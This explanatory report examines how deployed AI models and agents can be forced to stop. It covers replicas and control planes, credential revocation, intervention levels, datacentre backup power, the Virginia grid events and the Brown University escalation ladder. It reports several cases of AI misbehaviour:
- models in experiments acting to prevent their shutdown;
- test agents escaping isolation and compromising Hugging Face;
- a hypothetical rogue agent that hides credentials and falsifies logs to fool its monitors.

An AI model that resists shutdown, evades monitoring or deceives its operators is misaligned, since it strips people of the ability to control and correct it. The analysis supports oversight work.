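# Designing AI deployment so that shutdown remains physically possible

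## How a deployed AI model runs, and where it can be stopped

An AI model in commercial use runs on specialised chips in one or more datacentres and depends on electricity, cooling, network connections and stored files. Whoever controls one of these can stop all or part of the model. An off-switch is any mechanism by which people can force a model to stop running. Legislators and journalists usually call it a "kill switch", a phrase used in several 2026 bills. Whether people can force a model to stop is a separate question from whether it resists shutdown. Cutting power to its chips halts it even if it resists, and a model that never resists may still be hard to shut down if nobody knows which machines it runs on.

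Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single-button kill switch for AI, because a company can turn off individual servers but the strongest systems run across many of them.

An AI model is stored as a file of weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. Anyone who has this file and enough suitable chips can run the model. These chips, called accelerators, are built for the arithmetic that AI models use, and the common kinds are GPUs and Google's TPUs. Running a trained model to answer requests or drive an agent is called inference.

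### From a request to the chips and back

When an employee of a bank types a question into the bank's internal assistant, the question may first pass through a gateway that the bank operates. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one such gateway, which runs in several regions and connects a company's software to models from several vendors. The gateway checks who is calling, applies the company's policy, attaches a credential the vendor accepts, and forwards the call. The caller does not need to know where the model runs.

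The gateway can already stop a request if the policy forbids it. Its engineers made the policy check fail closed, so that requests stop if the check breaks, and the usage meter fail open, so that requests continue if the meter breaks. Designers of off-switches must also choose whether requests stop or continue when the switch breaks.

The request travels from the gateway to the developer's application programming interface (API), the address at which outside programs reach the model. A load balancer then picks a replica, which is one running copy of the model. In the system that *ePACT* (2026) describes, the load balancer sends each request to the active replica with the fewest unfinished requests. A replica usually needs several accelerators because the weights are so large. Serving software splits the weights across these chips, which exchange partial results at set stages of the calculation,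 as *WarmServe* (2025) explains. The replica processes many users' requests in a batch and streams each answer back to its user. Since each accelerator holds only part of the weights, losing one will normally halt that replica, but the other replicas will keep answering requests.

A site is a datacentre, or a separately run part of one, that serves replicas. The control plane is the software that starts, stops, moves and restarts replicas across sites, and much of the difficulty of stopping a model comes from how well this software works. *Tangram* (2025) describes the process on a platform that loads models on demand. The weights are kept in permanent storage under an identifying number. When a request arrives, a controller sends it to a copy of the model that is already loaded or, if there is none, looks for idle GPUs on which to start one. After finishing its work, the copy waits briefly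 before the platform terminates it and clears the weights from GPU memory. Killing every running copy on such a platform therefore stops the model only until the next request, when the platform loads the weights from storage again. To keep the model stopped, the operator has to do something more, such as close the API or withhold the stored file.

Automatic scaling could also counteract a partial shutdown. *WarmServe* adds replicas when load rises, so if an operator removed half the replicas of a busy model, the control plane might start more. In *ModelLess* (2026), users set a minimum and maximum number of replicas, and a central dispatcher decides where every request goes and when engines start or stop. Requests don't specify which machine will handle them, so anyone trying to trace a harmful output to a particular rack would need the dispatcher's records.

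An "inactive" replica may still be running. When *ePACT* deactivates a replica, the replica stops accepting new requests but finishes those in progress, and its weights stay in GPU memory so that it can return to service quickly. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes a hidden replica, which is awake but receives no new requests, from a sleeping one, which has released its GPU memory but keeps its claim on the GPU. These are sensible ways to save time and money, but in an emergency a deactivated or hidden replica may still be working on the task that someone wants to interrupt.

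The control plane can also fail, which may leave operators without a quick way to give orders. OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters around the world, each a group of machines managed by one controller. On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service overloaded the control plane in most of the large ones. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, reports that the outage lasted four hours and affected nearly everything the company offered. According to OpenAI (2024), alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. and engineers had identified the root cause by 3:16, but the repair was very slow because the fault had locked them out. Nobody was trying to shut down a model, but an order to stop replicas normally goes through the same software. In such an outage, an operator with no other route to the machines could know exactly what to switch off and still be unable to do it.

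### Who supplies each part

The developer usually holds the weights and, if the stored file is encrypted, the decryption key. The accelerators may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that rents them out with storage and networking. The building may belong to someone else, such as a colocation landlord who leases space, power and cooling to tenants who install their own equipment. Accelerators need cooling as well as power, because without it they overheat and shut themselves down. A utility supplies electricity, the site has backup generators or batteries, and transit providers connect the site to the rest of the internet.

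A single model can depend on several sets of these suppliers. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its Claude models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. An off switch built into one manufacturer's chips would stop only part of that service.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a six-step ladder. The developer acts at the start of the ladder, and the utility and the government act at the end. The paper also notes that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to detect than those that could have trained it.

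Their hypothetical example uses ordinary commercial arrangements to show how ownership can leave a developer unable to shut down its model. A developer licenses the weights of a closed model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation datacentre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware. If the agent begins breaking into hospitals and utilities, the developer cannot shut it down.

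Shutdown is much simpler where one company controls the servers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial, a matter of unplugging a cable, but he considered a global one almost impossible. A global cut-off would involve many cables in buildings with different owners, and somebody would have to know which ones to unplug.

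### The model and the agent

An agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act, such as by running code, sending messages or moving money. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. That program is conventional software, so people can halt it in the usual ways, such as revoking a password or closing an account, whatever the model produces. But the program may run on a server that the model's developer does not own, and it can keep running after the model has stopped.

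Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article about the company's hosted agent service, describes how the parts of a deployed agent can run separately. The service has a harness, the loop of code that calls the model and passes its instructions to the right tools; a sandbox, where the model's code runs and its files are stored; and a session log, a permanent record of every event. Anthropic's engineers first put all three in one container, a sealed software environment on a server, but when the container failed, the session was lost. They then separated the parts so that each could fail or be replaced independently. If a sandbox fails now, the harness reports an error to the model, which can request a new sandbox. If a harness fails, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

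This redesign helps customers with long-running jobs, but it makes a forced stop harder because killing one container no longer ends the run. But many of the agent's credentials now sit in a vault outside the sandbox, and a separate proxy fetches them whenever the agent uses an outside service. The code that the model writes never touches them. Whoever controls the vault and the proxy can cut the agent off from those services without first finding each sandbox.

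Stopping the model thus has a different effect from stopping the agent program that calls it. Perez observes that if the model's servers stop responding, the program keeps running and instructions already issued may still take effect. If the program's server goes down, the model remains available to everyone else who calls it, and someone can restart the program on another machine. If one tool is cut off, the program may retry it or use a different tool to reach the same end. A program behind a multi-vendor gateway could perhaps continue with another company's model. Halting the system at any point does not recall messages or payments already sent.

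In an incident in July 2026, the people who could see the harm AI agents were doing had no access to the machines running them. During an internal OpenAI test of cyber skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion at its own end without knowing its source. OpenAI, which had access to the machines, did not trace the intrusion to its agents until four days later. Perez adds that someone could also have intervened at the agents' communication channel, a shared store of software components.

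### Levels of intervention

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, provides a useful vocabulary for these choices. It draws on industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. It places AI off-switches at several intervention levels, from the chips and buildings up to the software through which a system acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, whether or not they developed or own the technology. The actions available at each level range from narrow to broad.

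At the infrastructure level, a datacentre's operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole datacentre. The landlord or the utility can usually only do something closer to disconnecting the whole datacentre. At the network level, an owner such as a cloud company or transit provider can temporarily block a single internet address or cut the connections among many addresses.

The same range of options exists at higher levels. The developer or cloud company that runs the control plane can withdraw one replica or shut down all of them. For agents, Axios describes a product sold by the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or an entire company account by blocking the credentials involved. The owner at that level is usually the deployer, the business that built the agent or put it to work.

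The developer controls access to the model through its API, but it can block a particular group of users only if it can identify them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Feldgoise and colleagues argue that the choice of level should depend on the incident. Restricting API access or filtering an internet address may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped a contained environment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader actions at once, coordinated among owners who may never have dealt with one another. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident originates, which mechanism would end it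 with the least disruption, and how to reach that mechanism's owner. They would also need a way to confirm that the stop had worked, for reasons suggested by the last column of the table below.

| Level | Usual owner | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program, tools and credentials | Deployer | The agent's further actions through them | The model, for all other callers; any copy of the agent elsewhere |
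| Access through the API | Developer | New requests from blocked callers | Replicas; agent programs and the instructions they already hold |
| Replicas and control plane | Developer or cloud company | New output from those replicas | Agent programs; stored weights, ready to load again |
| Network | Cloud company, colocation landlord or transit provider | Traffic over the blocked connections | Replicas and programs inside the site |
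| Chips and power | Datacentre operator, colocation landlord or utility | Computation on those machines, once backup power is also off | Replicas at other sites; agent programs hosted elsewhere |

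## What it means for shutdown to stay physically possible

A shutdown order at any one of these levels stops some things and leaves others running. The claim that people can shut a model down is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what has to stop, how soon and for how long. Under a stricter definition, shutdown stays physically possible when people can halt every running copy of a model within a stated time, by means the model cannot block, and can keep every copy halted, with consequences they would be willing to accept.

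Published definitions tend to be looser or wider. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes an off-switch as a mechanism that allows the "effective shutdown" of a system, without specifying what counts as effective. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. Such a halt would be hard to achieve without first being able to stop one deployed model.

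### Five tests

The definition includes tests of speed, completeness, independence, lasting effect and cost. Speed, completeness and lasting effect can be combined into one condition. Suppose people order a shutdown at time t₀ and have set a time limit of T. Let N(t) be the number of copies of the model running at time t. Then N(t) must stay at zero from t₀ + T until those people decide to restart the model.

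Shutdown requires every copy to be halted at the same time. An operator might clear ten sites in turn, taking twenty minutes on each, while the control plane refills each site an hour after it empties. The operator would eventually have halted every copy, but no more than about three sites would ever be empty at once.

How short T should be depends on the harm. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 order on its two models, according to a headline that Perez cites. Perez also imagines an agent that sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. A 90-minute limit would be useless against such an agent, as would any procedure that begins with a phone call to a datacentre. An operator may need to revoke an agent's credentials within seconds, but can perhaps take an hour or more to shut down whole sites.

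Whether a shutdown is complete depends on which copies of the model are included. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as covering the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. A developer could have met that standard while a licensee's modified copy kept running in a leased datacentre, as in the Brown University example. The test used here covers every copy, whoever holds it, including hidden and deactivated replicas that still occupy GPU memory.

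A shutdown mechanism passes the independence test only if it would work no matter what the model outputs or does with its tools. Past good behaviour isn't enough to show this, because the test covers everything the model could do.

Cost covers lost service, damaged equipment and harm to people who rely on the system. Whether people are "willing to pay" it depends on how much danger they believe they face at the time, and their evidence may be poor. If a company would accept a shutdown only after proof of catastrophe, the shutdown will probably come too late.

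### Measures that fall short of a shutdown

Throttling limits how much work a model does. It may give operators more time to respond, but a throttled agent can still finish a harmful task slowly. Confinement also restricts a model without shutting it down. Perez recounts that in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI paused any internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. That may have been a sensible response, but it wasn't a shutdown, because development continued.

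Withdrawing a product cuts off customers' access to a model, but it does not require the accelerators to go idle, and a company can reverse it quickly. Anthropic withdrew two models and redeployed the public one worldwide on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

Shutting down a model does not require deleting its weights, and deleting them may not stop it. Erasing the stored file does not stop a replica that has already loaded the weights into GPU memory, and it does not remove copies held elsewhere. Deletion also makes a false alarm more harmful, because the developer may permanently lose the model and evidence about what went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the weights when officials order a stop.

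Corrigibility, a model's own willingness to be stopped, is a separate property. *The Singapore Consensus* describes it as difficult to guarantee because it is hard to prove that a goal-directed system has no incentive to interfere. Willingness also carries some risks that physical control would not prevent. For example, Perez reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

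### The argument for physical means

The case for relying on chips, power and networks, rather than on the model's training, has five premises:

1. The model needs accelerators to run.
2. People can find those accelerators.
3. They can cut them off without the model's cooperation.
4. They can do this faster than copies can start elsewhere.
5. Someone with the authority to do it will do it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the familiar "just switch it off" argument assumes people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They accept that these assumptions often hold for a model on known infrastructure. Each assumption needs examining separately because evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

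The largest models still seem to need accelerators today, but hardware and software are both improving. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. If that trend continues, an ability that needs a datacentre now could run on a desktop computer in a year or so.

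The models that fit on a gaming card, however, are smaller ones that match older frontier models. The original large models still need several accelerators per replica, though compression can reduce the number. A gaming card is also an accelerator and stops when somebody unplugs it, so cheap hardware mainly makes the machines harder to find.

Who holds the weights matters most when finding the machines to shut down. The Brown University paper notes that the possible sites are numerous and often small. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, but that delay was in connecting the harm to its source. Once a developer knows which model to stop, its own records should list the machines, provided the weights have stayed with the developer and its cloud suppliers. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends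 that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources, which would help officials who lack such records.

No list exists for a stolen copy, or for one that an AI system has made of itself outside its developer's control. Barnett and Scher leave open how the world would shut down a capable system that had escaped. They suggest learning from computer worms and from rules that require companies to check who their customers are. The premise therefore holds only while the weights stay where people put them, so a developer that guards its weights badly also weakens its ability to shut the system down.

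The main advantage of physical shutdown is that it can cut off the accelerators without the model's cooperation. A circuit breaker, for example, works regardless of the text a model produces. Perez reports that, in controlled experiments, leading models have sometimes acted to prevent people from shutting them down.

Operators seldom shut equipment down at the breaker. They usually use management software, and even dedicated safety equipment may run on software that an intruder can change. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, which bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. The investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. People carried out that attack, but a capable model with access to the same controllers could in principle do similar damage,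 and the staff might not know until they needed to shut something down.

The objection applies only to switches that the model can reach through software. Perez therefore argues that shutdown must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent, and Barnett and Scher ask whether each datacentre has several independent ways to shut off. Perez also wants the mechanism to authenticate the shutdown order and check that its sender has the authority to give it, because otherwise an impostor could shut down a healthy service.

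Even a switch that always works may be too slow, because the control plane can restart replicas automatically, while cutting power at a remote building may require a call, a decision and a technician. *The Singapore Consensus* names the distributed nature of AI systems as one reason shutdown is hard, before it considers systems that resist.

Shutdown takes even longer when it depends on several owners. Perez gives the example of the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to work together to contain it, and one participant recalled that their coalition could not force anyone to do anything.

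Besides stopping running copies faster, operators can prevent new ones from starting. A new copy needs the weights, free accelerators and software that will start it. If operators freeze the control plane and withhold the decryption key before they begin cutting power, they can shut down sites one at a time without new copies replacing the ones they stop. Time-limited leases, under which a site loses the right to serve the model unless someone renews it, would have a similar effect. With these measures, operators could plausibly shut down a model that its developer still controls. The measures do little against somebody who already has an unencrypted copy and enough chips to run it.

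The remaining premise is that people will stop the machine when they should, and experience with simpler machines gives reason to doubt it. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Perez also cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so every time. Pilots have the training and authority to stop, so these don't seem to be enough.

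Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. This figure is a poor guide to what a datacentre operator would do in an emergency, because the records include deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores. The study is more useful for showing what was missing when a stop would have been possible. For informational, economic and social harms it was mostly legal authority, and for physical harms and agentic systems it was mostly the technical capacity to stop. A government may also choose to go without the authority. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the British Cabinet Office rejected a proposed last-resort power because the country "cannot simply turn AI off".

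Preparation seems to change behaviour. After the death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One pair of accidents proves little, but it fits RAND's advice that AI developers should establish procedures for escalating an alarm and rehearse them regularly. Some stops need no decision at the time because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, automatic limits can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the underlying problem. Someone still has to choose the signal beforehand and accept false alarms.

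Physical controls directly support only the claim that people can cut off the accelerators without the model's help. The other claims depend on records of where the model runs, control of the weights and clear legal powers.

### Four difficult cases

#### The model can alter the building's controls

Suppose a datacentre operator uses the model it hosts as a maintenance assistant. The assistant can update the software that runs the door locks and the remote power switches. Staff practise an emergency stop every quarter, and it works every time.

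This arrangement fails the independence test even though the drills succeeded. A drill in which the model does not interfere shows only that the switches work without interference. A manual breaker would help only if staff could reach it, so a breaker behind a door that opens only on a software command has the same weakness. Access can also be indirect. If the model writes updates that technicians install without reading, it can alter the controls almost as easily as if it had the password.

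Read literally, "means the model cannot block" might rule out every method of shutdown, because a model could always try to persuade a guard not to act. A workable reading is that no software the model can reach lies between the person and the switch, and that more than one person can carry out the shutdown. The operator in this example could meet that standard by adding mechanical keys and hand-operated breakers and removing the assistant's access to both systems.

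#### The agent carries on with another model

An operator halts every copy of a model, but an agent program that had been using it switches to a competitor's model and continues a harmful task. The model's shutdown has succeeded on every test, but the harm continues because, as Sienicki and Sienicki put it, stopping a component differs from stopping the process it takes part in.

An agent that loses access to one model supplier may now be able to finish its task with another. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as the leading closed models.

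It seems better to apply the five tests separately to the model and to the agent, with the agent's own copies, credentials and owners, than to widen the definition to cover any program that might take over the task. No developer could meet the wider definition, because it would have to control its competitors' models too. Blocking an agent's credentials works whichever model the agent uses. According to Axios, MuleSoft claims that with its product "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but that can be true only of accounts and tools that depend on the credentials it controls.

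#### Hospitals depend on the system

In another case, operators can halt every copy of a model in minutes and keep them all halted, but several hospitals use the model to prioritise patients and manage drug orders. The shutdown meets the criteria for speed, completeness, independence and lasting effect. Whether the disruption is acceptable depends on what the hospitals do next.

According to *The Singapore Consensus*, a basic difficulty with off-switches is that critical tasks such as driving have to pass to specialised systems that reduce the risk after a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but has no workable alternative to it. Stopping the system therefore becomes harder, and each year the people in charge become less likely to do it.

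Independent fallback systems, staff who can still do the work, and rehearsed transitions would all make a shutdown less disruptive. The fallback must not depend on the same model or failing cloud service. Extra replicas at other sites protect the hospitals from an ordinary failure, but they also give operators more copies to stop in an emergency. A separate, simpler system would protect patients without adding more copies.

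A hospital's tolerance for interruption also affects how early officials will order a shutdown. They can act on moderate suspicion if a false alarm means a few hours of paperwork, but they'll wait for stronger evidence if it means cancelled operations, and a dangerous system will run for longer. S.B. 1047 would have addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it would not have given hospitals a backup.

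#### The weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, shutdown in the strict sense is no longer possible. The developer can still stop the copies it serves, and cloud companies can stop those they host, but the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Nobody knows how many private copies exist, so nobody can show that N(t) has reached zero, and anyone with a saved file can start the model again.

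This case also supports a broader objection. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index. If everyone will soon have access to a model of similar ability, an elaborate off-switch for the closed one might seem to achieve very little.

Four months can still matter a good deal if people use them to repair the vulnerabilities that the closed model could exploit. The closed model may also have a fault that an equally capable open model lacks. Even models with public weights need chips, so cutting off large sites could reduce how many copies run at once, which may be enough to slow an attack that depends on running many copies. These are reasons to keep partial controls, but such controls do not make shutdown complete, and they become less effective as capable models come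 to run on cheaper hardware.

A developer therefore has to make the decision before publishing the model. Barnett and Scher suggest asking whether the world could still carry out a halt if the model were public, as one possible threshold for deciding which models should not spread.

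## Cutting the power to a datacentre

Cutting the electricity is the most direct physical control, but engineers design datacentres to keep running when the grid fails. The backup equipment that protects customers from a blackout will also keep a model running if someone cuts the grid supply to stop it. Whether a power cut works depends mainly on where along the supply someone makes the cut.

### From the grid to the chip

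Electricity reaches a large datacentre at high voltage, and a substation at or near the site steps it down. Inside the site, it passes through a transfer switch, which can connect the building to either the grid or the site's own generators. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which stores enough energy to keep the servers running while the generators start. Distribution panels feed the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in each rack convert alternating current to direct current, and small regulators beside each accelerator lower the voltage to about one volt for the chip.

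The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Incident Review* (January 2025) describes the common designs for an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In a centralised design, each UPS supports 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment from a shared bank of batteries. A decentralised design puts many small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. Some sites use a flywheel instead of batteries, with a clutch that connects it to a diesel engine.

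Anyone planning a cut needs to know where the site keeps its backup batteries and how many paths feed each rack. Opening a breaker between a centralised UPS and the racks stops the racks at once. If the batteries are in the racks, opening the breaker that feeds them leaves each rack running until its battery is empty. Large sites commonly feed each rack along two separate paths so that technicians can service one without interrupting the servers. Opening the breaker on only one path therefore leaves the servers running.

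### When only the grid feed fails

When the grid voltage drops, the UPS takes over instantly. Its batteries last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or start a generator, according to NERC. In a flywheel system, the diesel engine starts before the flywheel runs out of energy. The site then runs on its generators for as long as they have fuel.

A datacentre can run on backup power for a long time. In the 2024 Virginia incident described below, most of the affected datacentres stayed off the grid for hours. A July 2026 Axios article, *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, describes another Virginia site that ran on backup diesel generators while its main supply, a set of gas turbines, was down for 24 hours. Fuel deliveries can keep generators running longer.

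If a datacentre's backup generators start after people cut the grid feed, the accelerators keep running until the generators stop. The cut therefore meets a time limit for shutdown only if the generators can run for less time than that limit. With a limit of one hour and fuel for a day, the accelerators stop about 23 hours late. If staff disable the generators before cutting the feed, the accelerators stop when the batteries run out.

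Lamendola warns in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* that a computer room does not lose all its power when first responders shut off the main supply, because a UPS or generator may still be feeding it. To stop the accelerators immediately, someone has to break the circuit downstream of the last source of stored energy.

| Where someone cuts the supply | What the accelerators do |
|---|---|
| Grid feed or substation | Run on batteries, then on generators for hours or longer |
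| Grid feed and generators together | Run until the batteries are empty |
| Between a centralised UPS and the racks, on both paths | Stop at once |
| Upstream of racks that contain their own batteries | Run until those batteries are empty |
| Inside the rack, after its battery | Stop at once |

### Three mass disconnections in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of datacentres, and three grid faults there since 2024 have shown what happens when many of them lose normal grid power at once.

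At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of datacentre demand dropped off the grid. NERC found that the datacentres' own protective controls had moved them to backup power, and that no utility equipment had disconnected them.

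Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of sites that disconnected from the grid at 60. Most disconnected at the same moment, 16 seconds after the first fault, because many datacentres count disturbances and switch to their backup supply after a set number, typically three within one minute. They then stay on backup until somebody manually reconnects them. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third fault and did not return for hours.

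A similar event on 17 February 2025 also involved about 1,500 MW, according to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. The largest so far came on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account alongside preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m. a conductor pulled free from its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line. Within 24 seconds of the line first opening, Dominion had lost 2,970 MW of demand. The loss raised the voltage, which about a minute later caused another 1,099 MW of datacentres to switch to their generators. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

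In all three events, the utility saw demand disappear while the sites switched to backup power and kept running. The sites would probably have kept running in the same way if a utility had deliberately cut them off to stop a model. A meter reading of zero is also poor evidence that the computers are off, which makes it harder to confirm a shutdown from outside.

The events also show how a sudden mass cut can endanger the grid. Power stations must match demand from moment to moment. When demand drops suddenly, the surplus speeds up the generators and raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (Hz), while voltage rises on the lightly loaded lines. Power Magazine explains that power stations already at minimum output cannot reduce it further. Operators also have to switch off capacitor banks, which normally support the voltage.

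Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz in 2024 and 60.092 Hz in 2026. In July 2026, PJM's total demand fell by less than 4%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, but demand in Dominion's area fell by about 22% in a minute. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, when it was allowed 30, and reported no significant effect on reliability. The headline about Virginia narrowly avoiding power cuts in 2024 seems too strong, since NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. NERC was concerned about what would happen as these loads grew, and the 2026 event was two and a half times as large. In March 2026, *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reported a NERC warning that the largest datacentres could cause cascading outages if nobody regulated them.

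Cutting power downstream of the backup supply doesn't avoid this danger, because it removes the same demand from the grid as cutting the grid feed. A system of PJM's size should be able to handle the loss of one 100 MW site, but turning off every large site in northern Virginia at once could cause a bigger disturbance than any of the three so far.

Regulators are now writing rules for these customers, though their aim is to protect the grid. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December. Wharton expects requirements to follow in 2027 for sites to stay connected to the grid during voltage disturbances from minor faults. Under NERC's draft rules, the owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 MW on high-voltage connections would have to register. Officials could use that register to find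 out whom to call about a large site, but a smaller site running a dangerous model might not be in it.

### The Brown University analysis

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, the Brown University paper, examines whether US authorities could cut power to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Colgan and colleagues make this the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most costly.

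| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection or withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure the developer does not control |
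| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Datacentre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Officials must reach many private parties and may miss a path; their legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

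Officials would need to cut the power only if earlier measures had failed. The developer might refuse to act or be unable to, someone or something might have turned its credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, or by feeding them false monitoring data.

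Several layers of defence therefore provide less protection than they appear to. Suppose each of the first five rungs fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. If one breach of the monitoring system can disable all of them, the chance of total failure is at least as high as the chance of that breach. Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would try to cause a simultaneous failure, so officials should not dismiss one as bad luck.

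Their case concerns a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. It does not depend on a threat to civilisation, which might lead officials to quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, the agent in leased colocation space gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations over several weeks. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

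The paper identifies five ways a power shutdown order could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power like that which kept datacentres running in two recent events, and legal and institutional uncertainties. It also accepts that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other machines before people detect it and issue an order.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a datacentre's power fast enough to stop a rogue AI. Grid law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer, or for a computing facility whose autonomous activity harms people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually obtain a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

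Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the main federal emergency power over electricity, is for supplying power rather than cutting it. Under regulations reproduced by PJM (2024), it allows the Department of Energy to order the temporary connection of facilities, or the generation or delivery of electricity. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used emergency authority to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. The act also leaves retail connections of any size to the states. According to ENR's *Energy sector debates new US rules*, the federal government now claims jurisdiction over connecting large loads to the transmission system, although FERC has not historically exercised it. An official who needed to cut power quickly might therefore have to establish whether the state or federal government was responsible before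 asking anyone to act.

Texas passed a law in June 2025 that directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting large customers during grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. But those standards might not apply to a datacentre running an AI agent that is breaking into hospitals, because that does not obviously create a grid emergency.

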